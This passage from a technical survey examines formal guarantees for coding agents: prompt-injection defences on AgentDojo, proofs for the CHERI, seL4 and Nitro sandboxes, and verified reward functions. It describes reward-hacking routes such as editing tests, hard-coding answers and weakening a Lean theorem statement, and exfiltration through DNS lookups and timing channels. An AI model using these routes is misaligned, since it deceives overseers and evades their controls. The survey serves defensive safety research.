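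After the endorsement, the stranger's text can influence which library the agent installs, so noninterference from untrusted to trusted data no longer holds. The amount of influence depends on what the program endorses. If the program first checks that the name is one of eight approved libraries, the stranger can choose among eight outcomes, which is at most three bits of influence. If it endorses whatever the model extracts from the report, the stranger can choose any package.

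Garby and colleagues proved that noninterference still holds for an observer who considers only confidentiality, for every program and however often it endorses something. Swapping the confidentiality and integrity parts of the label gives a construct that makes a secret public and leaves the integrity guarantee intact.

They tested endorsement on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. They ran its 16 banking tasks three times each, without attacks. An agent based on Qwen3.7-plus completed 36 of 48 runs with endorsement and 30 of 48 without it. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 31 and 26. The confidence intervals are about 20 percentage points either way, so these totals are weak evidence of a difference. However, three of the tasks require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file, which is impossible without endorsement, so some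 difference is expected.

The attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both on the same task, in which the agent had to make a payment according to a file that the attacker controlled. Without endorsement, the interpreter would have blocked that payment, along with every legitimate payment of the same kind. The low total somewhat overstates how much the labels contributed. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the labels weren't needed because the plan that the model writes before it sees any untrusted data would never include the step the attacker needs.

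In these experiments the planning model decided what to endorse, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing prevents a careless planner from endorsing freely. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to a confirmation step, where a person or another model sees the exact value and its source. The system protects agents that keep notes between sessions. Its noninterference theorem, checked in Lean for a single user, compares two runs that have the same user input, random choices and timing, and differ only in their untrusted data. If everything the confirmation step displays and every decision made there are also the same, the agent behaves identically in both runs. Untrusted data can therefore influence the agent only through the confirmation step's displays and decisions.

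In Jiang and colleagues' system, a confirmation permits more than the user may realise. It covers one exact value for one tool, and the agent can reuse the value with that tool without asking again. The confirmation isn't tied to a task, a time, or the other arguments of the call. A user who confirms an account number so that the agent can pay one invoice has also permitted later payments to that account, for any amount that passes the remaining checks.

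## Sandbox rules

Cedar rules, labels and confirmation steps apply to actions the agent proposes, whereas a sandbox must limit the programs those actions start. The agent may have just written some of that code, so a proof about a sandbox assumes that the running program can do anything its interface allows, as the Dafny proof did for the learned model.

### Confinement as a theorem

An authority is something a program is able to do, such as write to one region of memory or connect to one host. Let s be the state of the machine, and let Reachable(s) be every authority that the running program has or could obtain by its own efforts. Confinement means that this set never grows:

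```
for every program and all states s and s′,
if    s leads to s′ in any number of steps inside the sandbox
then  Reachable(s′) ⊆ Reachable(s)
```

The set has to include authorities the program could obtain later. Suppose the program may read a memory location that contains an authority to write somewhere else. If the set contained only the authorities the program holds now, reading that location would enlarge the set, and the theorem would be false even for a correct sandbox.

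As with the invariant about /work/tests, the proof is by induction, so it only has to show that no single instruction enlarges the set. This is difficult because a real processor has many instructions, and any of them could break the property.

### CHERI capabilities

CHERI is a set of extensions to processor designs, under development since 2010, that builds authorities into the hardware. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number, and a program can try to use any number as an address. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities. A capability contains an address, the bounds of the memory region it applies to, and permissions such as load, store or execute. A separate tag bit marks it as valid. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag and the capability stops working, so a program cannot forge one.

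*Rigorous engineering for hardware security*, by Nienhuis, Joannou and colleagues, gives the example of a C program that stores a four-byte number x at address 0x14 and a secret key right after it, at 0x18. A programming error moves a pointer from x to the next position and reads from there. An ordinary processor returns the key, but on a CHERI processor the capability for x still has bounds that end before 0x18, so the read causes a hardware exception.

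To state the theorem, they first define when one capability has no more authority than another. Leaving out a few minor fields, the definition is:

```
c ≤ c′   if   c has no valid tag
         or   c = c′
         or   both are valid and unsealed,
              bounds(c) ⊆ bounds(c′)  and  permissions(c) ⊆ permissions(c′)
```

A program can hold a sealed capability and pass it on, but cannot modify it or use it to access memory. Compartments, which are separate parts of a program, use sealed capabilities to call each other. When code in one compartment invokes a matching pair of sealed capabilities, the processor unseals both and jumps to a fixed entry point in the other compartment.

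Reachable(s) is then the smallest set that satisfies these rules:

- It contains every valid capability in a register the program can always access.
- If it contains an unsealed capability that permits loading capabilities, it also contains every valid capability stored within those bounds.
- If it contains c′, it also contains every valid c with c ≤ c′.
- If it contains a capability and the authority to seal or unseal it, it also contains the sealed or unsealed version.

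The confinement theorem for CHERI, which Nienhuis and colleagues call reachable capability monotonicity, is:

```
if    s is a valid state
and   no capability in Reachable(s) permits access to system registers
and   s leads to s′ without leaving the current domain
then  Reachable(s′) ⊆ Reachable(s)
```

A program leaves its domain when it invokes a sealed pair or causes an exception, because the processor then runs other code, which has its own capabilities. The condition about system registers is needed because code with access to them could change how the processor translates addresses, and an unchanged capability could then refer to different physical memory.

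The processor has about 180 instructions. The team mapped each of them to nine kinds of abstract action, such as loading a capability or restricting one, and proved a property of each kind. The theorem follows from these properties:

- If an instruction restricts c′ to produce c, the property for restriction gives c ≤ c′, so c was already reachable.
- If it loads a capability from memory, the property for loading guarantees that the program held a capability that permits this, so the loaded capability was already reachable.
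- If it stores a capability in memory, the program had that capability in a register, so loading it again later adds nothing.
- If it does only arithmetic, it creates no valid capability.

It also follows that if no reachable capability permits a store to some location, that location's contents do not change while the program remains in its domain. A further theorem shows that code in a compartment can write only to the memory it was given, and can leave only through an exception handler or an entry point it was given. The theorem assumes that the reachable capabilities fit the intended limits at the start, so whoever sets up the compartment must ensure that they do.

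The theorems cover the complete CHERI-MIPS instruction set, for code in both user mode and kernel mode, in a model detailed enough to boot an operating system. The proofs are 33,000 lines of Isabelle, of which scripts generated 16,000, and Isabelle checks them in 25 minutes. Inventing and proving the properties took about three person-years, out of roughly 120 for the whole CHERI project.

The design was already mature, but the proofs exposed several bugs, each of which could have led to a vulnerability. For example, older store instructions could write one byte past the permitted region, and some unaligned loads could read memory without permission, a bug also present in the hardware implementation. The team also found that one security property in the CHERI documentation was false as written, because it implied that a reference monitor would lose access to its own memory as soon as it was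 called.

The theorems are about the instruction set, so a chip that implements it incorrectly can violate them. The model has a single processor core and omits timing and power consumption. It also lets the chip's designer choose some results, and a maliciously designed chip could leak data through those choices while conforming to the architecture.

### Universal contracts

The CHERI theorem stops applying when the program calls another compartment. Sandboxed programs routinely make such calls, for example to have a supervisor fetch a library. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (Huyghebaert, Keuchel and colleagues, 2023) handles these calls with a technique from program verification.

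A contract {P} code {Q} means that if P is true beforehand, the code runs without error and, if it finishes, Q is true afterwards. Engineers normally prove a contract for one particular piece of code. A universal contract applies to all code. Since a program is just data in memory that the processor fetches, decodes and executes, the contract is about the processor's own loop:

```
{ the program counter and all general registers hold safe values }
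    fetch-decode-execute loop
{ True }
```

The postcondition is empty because the loop never ends. The contract is useful because, in the team's logic, it also guarantees that every declared invariant holds after each step.

The definition of "safe" depends on the kind of value. A plain number is always safe. A capability to read or write memory is safe if an invariant guarantees that everything in its range is safe and stays safe. An "enter" capability, which the holder can only jump to, is safe if running the code it points to, with any safe values in the registers, breaks no invariant.

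Suppose the repair agent's supervisor keeps a list of permitted hosts in memory and gives the test suite an enter capability for its `fetch` function. An engineer proves that `fetch` never changes the list and that nothing given to the test suite provides access to the list. It follows from these two proofs and the universal contract that the list stays intact, however often the test suite calls `fetch` and whatever it does between calls.

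Huyghebaert and colleagues proved such contracts for two machines. One is a small capability machine of their own, with a subset of CHERI's instructions. The other is RISC-V with physical memory protection, a feature that lets the most privileged code set access rules for regions of memory. They used the RISC-V contract to verify a tiny kernel that protects its internal state from untrusted programs. Their RISC-V model has two protected regions instead of the usual 16 or 64, and no virtual memory.

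This approach handles calls back and forth, which Nienhuis and colleagues' theorem cannot, but it has been shown only for smaller or simplified machines. The contracts cover only integrity through direct channels, so they could protect the supervisor's list of hosts from changes but could not show that a key stays secret.

### WebAssembly

CHERI processors are rare, so most sandboxes enforce their limits in software. A WebAssembly program cannot make system calls. It has its own block of memory, and every access includes a check against the block's size. The program can affect anything else only by calling functions that the host supplies, so the list of those functions is its set of authorities.

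The safety theorem for WebAssembly 1.0 states that a program that passes the type checker can always take another step unless it has finished or stopped with a defined error. Because the semantics includes a bounds check in its rules for memory, the program cannot read or write the host's memory directly.

The theorem covers WebAssembly's semantics, but not the compiler that a runtime uses to turn WebAssembly into machine code. If a bug in the compiler removes one bounds check, the program may be able to read the host's memory. Bosamiya, Lim and Parno addressed this in 2022 with vWasm, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output stays inside the sandbox. Commonly used runtimes have no such proof for the whole compiler.

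The theorem also does not cover the supplied functions, so a file-writing function that fails to resolve ".." in paths would still expose the tests. The repair agent's test suite would have to be compiled to WebAssembly, along with any interpreter and native libraries it needs.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to a few basic services such as threads, memory management and messages. It also uses capabilities, but keeps them in its own memory. A program refers to a capability by an address, and can make up an address but not a capability.

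The proofs build on each other. In 2009, researchers completed a proof of functional correctness, which took around 25 person-years. It shows that the kernel's C code refines an abstract specification:

```
for every initial state s and sequence of transitions t,
results of the C code from s under t  ⊆  results of the specification from s under t
```

A later proof showed that the running thread's capabilities authorise every change to the system, a property called integrity. It also showed that, in suitable configurations, no thread gains authority, which is the confinement theorem at the level of a kernel.

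In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues added a proof of confidentiality. They divide the system into partitions, and a policy lists which partitions may send information to which others. Under the theorem, a form of noninterference, a partition can learn another's contents only through the permitted flows. The theorem assumes that all programs are malicious, work together and know the code and configuration of the whole system. The team proved it for the abstract specification, then used refinement to extend it to the 8,830 lines of C. They estimate that this approach reduced the effort by about a factor of ten.

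The theorem holds only for configurations in which no device can access memory directly, no partition can receive interrupts, and partitions take turns on a fixed schedule. A partition can still run an entire Linux system, so the repair agent's existing test suite could run in one.

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. It includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware. On some processors, a further proof covers the compiled program, so users don't need to trust the compiler. That is a considerable gain, since Heiser (2026) notes that the C compiler is itself hundreds of thousands of lines long and may interpret ambiguous C differently from the proofs.

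The seL4 proofs have to be done separately for each processor architecture. The seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4 News* in 2026 that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was complete. According to the foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration covers startup, debugging interfaces or address translation for devices.

Version 17.0.0, also released in 2026, fixed security problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported some of them. The audit shows that the list of assumptions is a good guide to where to look for bugs, but it isn't a fair comparison between verified and unverified code, because it concentrated on the unproved parts.

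### The Nitro Isolation Engine

A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one physical machine and isolates them from each other. Commercial hypervisors are too large to verify in full. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split one into a small core and untrusted services, so they could prove security properties of the whole hypervisor by verifying only the core.

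AWS has done something similar for its cloud. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced a small component, written in Rust, that controls the tables translating a virtual machine's memory addresses to physical memory. A virtual machine's ordinary loads and stores cannot reach another machine's memory if no entry in its table leads there. The rest of the hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it must call the engine to carry out any operation on their contents.

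Saidi announced in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine was available on all instances that use AWS's Graviton5 processor. According to Chong, Dockins and colleagues, the models and proofs have grown from around 260,000 lines of Isabelle in December 2025 to about 330,000 in 2026. The proofs establish that the verified operations match their specification and always finish. Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine don't change the private state of any other.

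Confidentiality is again a form of noninterference, this time stated for one step:

```
if    s₁ ~ s₂
then  step(s₁) ~ step(s₂)
```

Here ~ means that an observer cannot distinguish the states. The full theorem makes exceptions for information that a virtual machine is permitted to release. By induction, the property extends to any number of steps. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* mentions that the engine erases memory before reusing it. Otherwise, the next virtual machine could distinguish two states that differed only in the old contents, and the proof would fail.

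The proofs cover the operations that create, run and shut down a virtual machine, along with power management and some error handling. Chong and colleagues list PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller as future work. The proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Saidi's description of Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor is too broad, because the proofs cover only part of what one component does. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but until then outsiders have to rely on AWS's account of them.

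### Containers and system-call filters

Coding agents commonly run in containers, which have weaker guarantees. A container is a group of Linux processes with its own view of the file system and network. The administrator chooses which directories appear in it and which are writable, so making /work/tests read-only takes one line of configuration.

Many containers also have a system-call filter, a short program that the kernel runs to allow or refuse each system call. The filter receives the number of the call and the raw values of its arguments. When a program opens a file, the path argument is the memory address where the path's text begins, and the filter cannot read that memory. It can block all attempts to open files, but it cannot allow files in /work/src while blocking those in /work/tests.

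An engineer could prove what a given filter permits, since filters are short and have no loops. But the Linux kernel enforces both the filter and the container's view of the file system. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code and no proof of correctness, and all containers on a machine share one copy of it. A bug in any permitted system call may let a program take over the kernel and bypass every rule.

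Containers have the advantage that their rules are about files, whereas the theorems about seL4 and Nitro are about memory and virtual machines. An administrator can combine the two kinds of protection by running the container inside a virtual machine. A program that breaks out of the container then controls the virtual machine's Linux kernel but still has to get past the hypervisor.

### A specification for the repair agent

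The repair agent's programs should write only inside /work and never to the tests, connect only to packages.example, and start without any credentials. The administrator first moves the deployment key out of /work, because a rule about one path would miss a copy of the file. The permitted authorities are then

```
A  =  { read q     |  q in /work or in the system libraries }
   ∪  { write q    |  q in /work but not in /work/tests }
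   ∪  { connect h  |  h = packages.example }
```

and the specification has three parts, where s₀ is the state when the program starts:

```
(Start)    Reachable(s₀) ⊆ A
(Confine)  if s₀ leads to s, then Reachable(s) ⊆ Reachable(s₀)
(Effects)  every read, write and connection in a step from s
           uses an authority in Reachable(s)
```

Suppose a program writes to q at some point in the session. By Effects, the authority to write to q is in Reachable(s). By Confine, it was already in Reachable(s₀), and by Start it is in A. So q is in /work but not in /work/tests. The same argument shows that every connection is to packages.example and that no program reads the key. This closes the hole in P, since a program that never reads the key cannot put it in the address it fetches. Effects serves the same purpose for running programs as the typed-interface assumption does in the containment proof.

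| Clause | What a proof can cover | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Writable paths | seL4 or Nitro confines the program to its own virtual machine | The software that copies files out follows the path rules |
| One reachable host | seL4 or WebAssembly leaves the program only a channel to a proxy | Name resolution, and the proxy itself |
| No inherited credentials | On some hardware, seL4's proofs cover how the system is initialised | The administrator has listed every credential |
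| No leak of a secret held elsewhere on the machine | seL4 and Nitro have noninterference proofs | Shared caches and timing |

For the writable paths, the administrator can give the virtual machine a copy of the project. When the session ends, a small program outside the virtual machine copies back changed files, except those in /work/tests. The agent's programs may damage their own copy of the tests but not the originals, so whoever computes the reward should run the originals. The copying program must not follow symbolic links. It is short enough to verify with a tool like Dafny.

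The clause about credentials depends mostly on Start. A Linux program inherits environment variables and open files from the program that launched it. If the launcher has the key file open, the new program may be able to read it even if the file is outside its own view of the file system. The administrator should therefore launch programs with only the variables and open files they need. A theorem about credentials covers only those that the administrator included in the specification.

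### Name resolution, shared caches and timing

Networks deliver data to numerical addresses, so before a program can connect to packages.example, it must look up the address in the domain name system (DNS). Whoever controls the answer can choose where the program connects. The lookup can also leak data. If a program looks up 7f3a.attacker.example, the request normally reaches a server the attacker runs, where the attacker can read the text 7f3a, even if the sandbox blocks every connection to that server. Attackers have long used lookups to smuggle data past network filters. A proof does not cover this channel if its model leaves out lookups.

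An administrator can remove name lookups from the sandbox by having the program send its requests to an outside proxy, which looks up the one permitted name and checks the server's certificate. The specification then needs an assumption about the proxy and the certificate, but the program can no longer choose which names to look up. On Nitro, the specification needs a further assumption because virtual network cards are usually PCI devices, which the proofs don't cover yet.

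Leaks through caches and timing are harder to control. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If two programs share a cache, one can measure how long its own reads take and infer which data the other has used. Neither program reads the other's memory, so this doesn't violate Confine. The noninterference theorems would rule out this leak only if their models included the time each operation takes. The seL4 Foundation confirms that its confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels.

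Murray and colleagues describe a timing channel in the version of seL4 they verified. The kernel cannot switch partitions in the middle of most system calls, so a program can slightly delay the next partition by making a call just before its time runs out. By choosing whether to do this in each round, the program can send one bit at a time. They argue that nobody can remove all such channels on ordinary hardware, so the realistic aim is to reduce how much data they carry. This reduction protects large files but not keys, since a channel carrying one bit per second can leak a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes.

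AWS avoids some of these channels through the way it assigns hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* states that customers' virtual machines never share the L1 and L2 caches, which are closest to the processor core, or threads on the same core. This is a sensible precaution, but it does not follow from the Isabelle proofs.

For the repair agent, the administrator can avoid the problem by keeping the deployment key on a different physical machine. The specification then doesn't have to assume anything about shared caches to protect the key, because no program on the agent's machine uses it.

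## Reward functions

A sandbox can keep the repair agent's programs away from the original tests, but it has no influence on what the agent tries to do. That comes from training, and training follows the reward. Someone who says that a reward function "is verified" could mean any of four things:

| Claim | For the repair agent | Machine-checked proofs |
|---|---|---|
| The reward code computes the written formula | The program returns 1 exactly when the original tests pass | Rare, but within reach of ordinary program verification |
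| The formula ranks behaviours as intended | An honest fix has a higher return than an edited test | Possible for a given formula and a small model of the agent's surroundings |
| The training algorithm converges to the best policy for the formula | Unlimited training would find the behaviour with the highest return | Several, for finite problems and simple learners |
| The trained model behaves accordingly | The released agent fixes bugs and leaves the tests alone | None for a language model |

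("Policy" here means the agent's way of choosing actions, as in reinforcement learning.) None of these claims implies the next. If the formula has a sign error, a proof of the first claim shows only that the code computes the formula as written.

The literature on all four is thin. Q-learning, a standard training algorithm, dates from 1989, but it was 2025 before Zhang gave, in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, what he describes as the first machine-checked proof that its usual form converges.

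### From formula to code

A reward function is usually a short program that returns a number, so the first claim needs no special theory. The closest published example is a loss function, which returns a number that training is meant to reduce. *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning* (Chevallier, 2024) describes one that measures how badly a path breaks a rule written in temporal logic. Chevallier and Matthew Whyte defined it in Isabelle and proved that it agrees with the meaning of the logic. They then used Isabelle to generate code from the definition and connected that code to PyTorch, a common library for training neural networks. The resulting network learned paths from a demonstrator while following the rule.

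Two things slightly weaken the guarantee. Training needs a loss with usable gradients, so the function uses smooth versions of maximum and minimum, and the agreement is exact only in the limit as these approach the ordinary versions. PyTorch also computes with floating-point numbers, whereas the loss in the proof is a real number.

The main difficulty with the repair agent's reward is the condition "the tests pass", because the reward code computes the formula only if it runs the original tests rather than the agent's copy.

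### A ranking that depends on the discount factor

Suppose the session now continues after the tests pass, and a reviewer inspects the changes at step 12. An honest fix earns 1 at step 10. Editing the tests earns 1 at step 2 and loses 1 at step 12, when the reviewer notices. The returns are

```
honest   =  γ¹⁰
editing  =  γ² − γ¹²
```

| Discount factor γ | Honest fix | Editing the tests |
|---|---|---|
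| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.528 |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.094 |

The penalty is as large as the reward, but with γ = 0.9 it counts for only 0.28 by the time it arrives, while the early reward counts for 0.81. Dividing γ¹⁰ > γ² − γ¹² by γ² gives

γ⁸ + γ¹⁰ > 1

The left side grows with γ and passes 1 at about 0.926. "The honest fix has the higher return" is therefore false as a general statement, and the theorem needs the bound as a hypothesis:

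```
theorem honest_wins (γ : ℝ) (h : 0.926 ≤ γ) :
    γ^2 - γ^12 < γ^10
```

The theorem also assumes that the reviewer always notices the edit. If she notices it with probability q, editing has an expected return of γ² − q·γ¹². The honest fix then has a higher expected return only if q is above about 9 per cent with γ = 0.99, or above 56 per cent with γ = 0.95.

A bigger weakness is that the theorem compares only two routes. If an agent hard-codes the expected answers at step 3 and the reviewer misses it, the agent's return is 0.97 when γ = 0.99, which is higher than the return for the honest fix. A more useful theorem would state that no policy with the highest return ever cheats. Proving that requires a definition of cheating and a model of everything the agent could do.

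### Reward machines

The dependence on γ arose because the penalty came late. A reward function R(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)) depends on a single step, so if the agent edits a test, runs it and restores the file, nothing in the later steps reveals the edit. A reward machine adds a small memory. It has a finite set of memory states, a rule δ_u for updating the memory and a rule δ_r for the reward:

```
u_(t+1)  =  δ_u(u_t, step t)
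r_t      =  δ_r(u_t, step t)
```

For the repair agent, three memory states are enough:

| Memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | a write inside /work/tests | tampered | 0 |
| clean | the tests pass | done | 1 |
| clean | anything else | clean | 0 |
| tampered or done | anything | no change | 0 |

A run that edits a test before passing has a return of 0, because the memory never leaves "tampered". An honest run that succeeds at step n has a return of γⁿ, so it ranks higher for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Ordinary training algorithms still work if they treat the environment and the memory together as the state. The machine does not detect hard-coded answers, because no event in its table describes them.

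### Translating temporal logic into reward

An author can also write the rule in linear temporal logic (LTL) and have a tool generate the rewards. In LTL, G means "at every step" and F means "at some later step or now", so the rule for the repair agent is

```
G ¬edit  ∧  F pass
```

A tool converts the formula into an automaton that reads the run, then attaches rewards to the automaton's transitions. The translation is faithful if, in every environment it is meant for, every policy that maximises the expected return also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

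The obvious way of translating an LTL formula into a reward can favour the wrong policy when the behaviour never ends. Suppose an agent maintains a server and must keep rerunning the tests forever, which in LTL is G F run. The automaton for this formula accepts an execution if it takes certain "accepting" transitions infinitely often, and the obvious reward is 1 for each of them. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) compares two policies. One always takes an accepting transition every ten steps. The other has a 0.5 probability of taking one at every step forever, and otherwise never takes any. The first policy always satisfies the formula and earns 0.1 per step, while the second satisfies it half the time but earns 0.5 per step on average, so training favours the second.

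They also refuted a published claim. Sadigh and colleagues had proposed in 2014 that when a specification offers alternatives, the trainer can reward just one of them, and claimed that if some policy satisfies the specification with certainty, then at least one of these rewards, with suitable settings, leads to such a policy. The counterexample is a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner, the opposite corner is forbidden, and the agent must eventually settle permanently in either of the other two cells. It can rest or go, where "go" moves it along its row with probability p and along its column with probability 1 − p.

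Going once and then resting always works. Now suppose the reward is only for settling in the cell in the starting row. If the agent lands in the other good cell, resting there doesn't earn this reward, so its best choice is to go again. That leads to the forbidden corner with probability p and back to the start with probability 1 − p. The chance x of ending in the rewarded cell satisfies

```
x  =  p + (1 − p)·(1 − p)·x,    so    x  =  1/(2 − p)
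```

With p = 1/2, the agent that maximises this reward enters the forbidden corner in a third of runs. Rewarding the other cell gives x = 1/(1 + p), which is no better at p = 1/2.

Hahn and colleagues then give a translation that works. At each accepting transition, the run jumps to a special target with probability 1 − ζ, and only reaching the target counts. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the target with certainty, however rare they are. A run with only a few probably misses it if ζ is close to 1. Suppose a policy satisfies the formula with probability a, and let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before its runs settle into their final pattern. Then

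```
a  ≤  probability of reaching the target  ≤  a + (1 − ζ)·f
```

If the best policy beats every inferior one by at least δ, the translation is faithful for any ζ that satisfies (1 − ζ)·f < δ for all policies. With f = 20 and δ = 0.05, ζ must be above 0.9975. This threshold plays the same role as 0.926 in the theorem about the reviewer, but a trainer who doesn't know the environment doesn't know f or δ either. When some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works. The proof is on paper and not machine-checked.

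One of their experiments separates the second claim from the third. An agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions all along it but ultimately fails the specification, and the second starts accepting only at its end. The second chain satisfies the specification with certainty, so every ζ is correct in theory. But with a low ζ, Q-learning still gave the chains equal values after 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, and the resulting policy satisfied the specification half the time. With a higher ζ, the learned policy chose the second chain.

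When ζ is close to 1, the agent rarely reaches the target, which slows learning. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, instead reward every accepting transition, but multiply the reward by ζ after each one. Infinitely many rewards then add up to 1/(1 − ζ), however far apart they are. With ζ = 0.9, the reliable policy above is worth 10 and the unreliable one 5, so the two are ranked correctly. Hahn and colleagues prove that the expected total is always the probability of reaching the target divided by 1 − ζ, so both methods rank policies identically.

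Some specifications can only be expressed by a reward that depends on earlier steps. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that when training maximises the average reward per step, there is at least one environment and specification for which no reward function of single steps is faithful. It gives a general translation from specifications into reward machines, which can keep track of earlier steps. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines a specification with an ordinary reward, using a weight that, if large enough, gives the specification priority.

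### Shaping and proxies

The repair agent's reward is 0 until the tests pass, so it receives little feedback early in training. A trainer might add a bonus of 0.1 whenever a failing test starts to pass. But the agent can then break the test and fix it again to collect another bonus. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, collecting the bonus every second step forever is worth about 5, while finishing the repair is worth at most 1.

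Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 which bonuses are safe. Choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, such as the fraction of tests that pass. On a step from s to s′, add

```
γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Over an unending run from s₀, the discounted bonuses are

```
(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …  =  −Φ(s₀)
```

because each term cancels against the next. The bonus shifts the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The theorem has a converse: for any bonus on single steps without this form, there is some environment and reward where adding it changes which policies are best. If sessions can end, Φ must be 0 in the final state, since otherwise a leftover term depends on how the session ended.

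Shaping preserves mistakes in the original reward too. If hard-coding the answers had the highest return before, it still does.

The tests are a proxy for what the company wants, a fixed bug. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), define when an agent can game a proxy. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J′(π) its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ with

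```
J(π) < J(π′)   and   J′(π) > J′(π′)
```

so that moving from π′ to π improves the proxy and makes the true result worse. They prove that on the set of all randomised policies that depend only on the current state, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or give them all the same return.

A policy determines how often, with discounting, the agent takes each action in each state, and the expected return is the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of frequencies. If two reward functions define different directions, some small change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other.

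An approximately correct proxy is therefore always hackable on the full set of policies. The theorem doesn't establish how much damage hacking would do, or whether training would find the bad policies. Skalse and colleagues also show that on a finite set of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. This supports combining a reward with a permission policy, because removing options such as editing the tests can make the same proxy safer.

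### Proof checkers as rewards

A grader is a program, such as a test suite, that scores an agent's work. For an agent that writes proofs, Lean can be the grader. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) trains a model with one reward for a proof that Lean accepts and another for a failed proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) also uses Lean's feedback to reward individual tactics.

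The kernel rejects invalid proofs, but it can't check that a theorem is the one the trainer wanted. Suppose the trainer asks for a proof that the repair agent never changes its tests, and the model may write the whole file. Let `Inv` stand for the invariant I. Both of these statements could appear in it:

```
theorem safe (acts : List Action) : Inv (exec F₀ acts)

theorem safe (acts : List Action) (h : acts = []) : Inv (exec F₀ acts)
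```

The second covers only sessions in which the agent does nothing, and its proof is trivial. A grader that checks for a theorem named `safe` without `sorry` gives full reward for either. How often a model would discover this in training is an empirical question, but the reward does not favor the harder statement.

In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning*, each state is the proof written so far and each action appends one tactic, so the model can't go back and change the statement. The loophole is wider when a model writes both the statement and the proof. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) describes one such system, AutoOPT, which formalises its own research results and produced 7,384 lines of Lean about one optimisation method. An approved file contains the challenge, and a separate file contains the solution. The comparator tool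 rebuilt both and certified ten theorems. A trainer could set up a reward the same way, storing the statement and the definitions it uses where the model can't edit them.

Extra terms in a reward create more opportunities for error. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* also tried scoring proof style, which brought no obvious improvement. It describes shorter proofs as often more elegant, but its printed formula for the style term is the number of steps, which rewards longer proofs unless the term has a negative weight in the total.

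### A reward-learning theorem that is an axiom

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalises a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern in Lean. By this theorem, if someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function such that they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. Li then applies the result to AI and reports a proof that, "under specified conditions", learned reward models satisfy core rationality axioms such as completeness (any two lotteries are comparable) and transitivity.

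The Lean code declares this result as an `axiom`, so Lean accepts it without proof. Li acknowledges this in the appendix. The conditions are also weak, because a dataset has "sufficient coverage" if it contains at least one comparison.

The axiom even appears to be false as printed. A reward model in the code consists of a utility function and a preference relation. By default, the code computes the relation from the utility function, but Lean lets a user override this. One counterexample has two different lotteries p and q, a dataset that contains only "p over q", and a relation that holds only for that pair. These meet the axiom's conditions, so the axiom implies that the relation is complete. But the relation doesn't relate p to itself, so it isn't complete, and Lean can prove any statement from this contradiction.

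If the preference relation were always computed from expected utility, no axiom would be needed to make it complete and transitive. Expected utilities are real numbers, any two real numbers can be compared, and "at least as large as" is transitive. This short proof works for every utility function, including one that ranks deleting the tests above fixing the bug. Applied to a learned reward, it would show that the reward is consistent but give no evidence that it matches anyone's preferences.

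Li's result on safe exploration has a similar gap. Its proof returns a field that the definition of "safe exploration policy" already requires. `#print axioms` would list the reward-learning axiom for any theorem that uses it, but not an assumption built into a definition.

### Convergence proofs

The third claim has the best evidence. The simplest algorithm is value iteration, which assumes that the probability T(s, a, s′) of moving from s to s′ under action a is known. It starts with a guess V(s) for the best return obtainable from each state and repeatedly replaces V with BV, where

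```
(BV)(s)  =  max over a of  Σ over s′ of  T(s, a, s′)·( R(s, a, s′) + γ·V(s′) )
```

Measure the distance between two guesses, V and W, by their largest difference at any state. Applying B to both shrinks this distance by at least the factor γ:

```
‖BV − BW‖  ≤  γ·‖V − W‖
```

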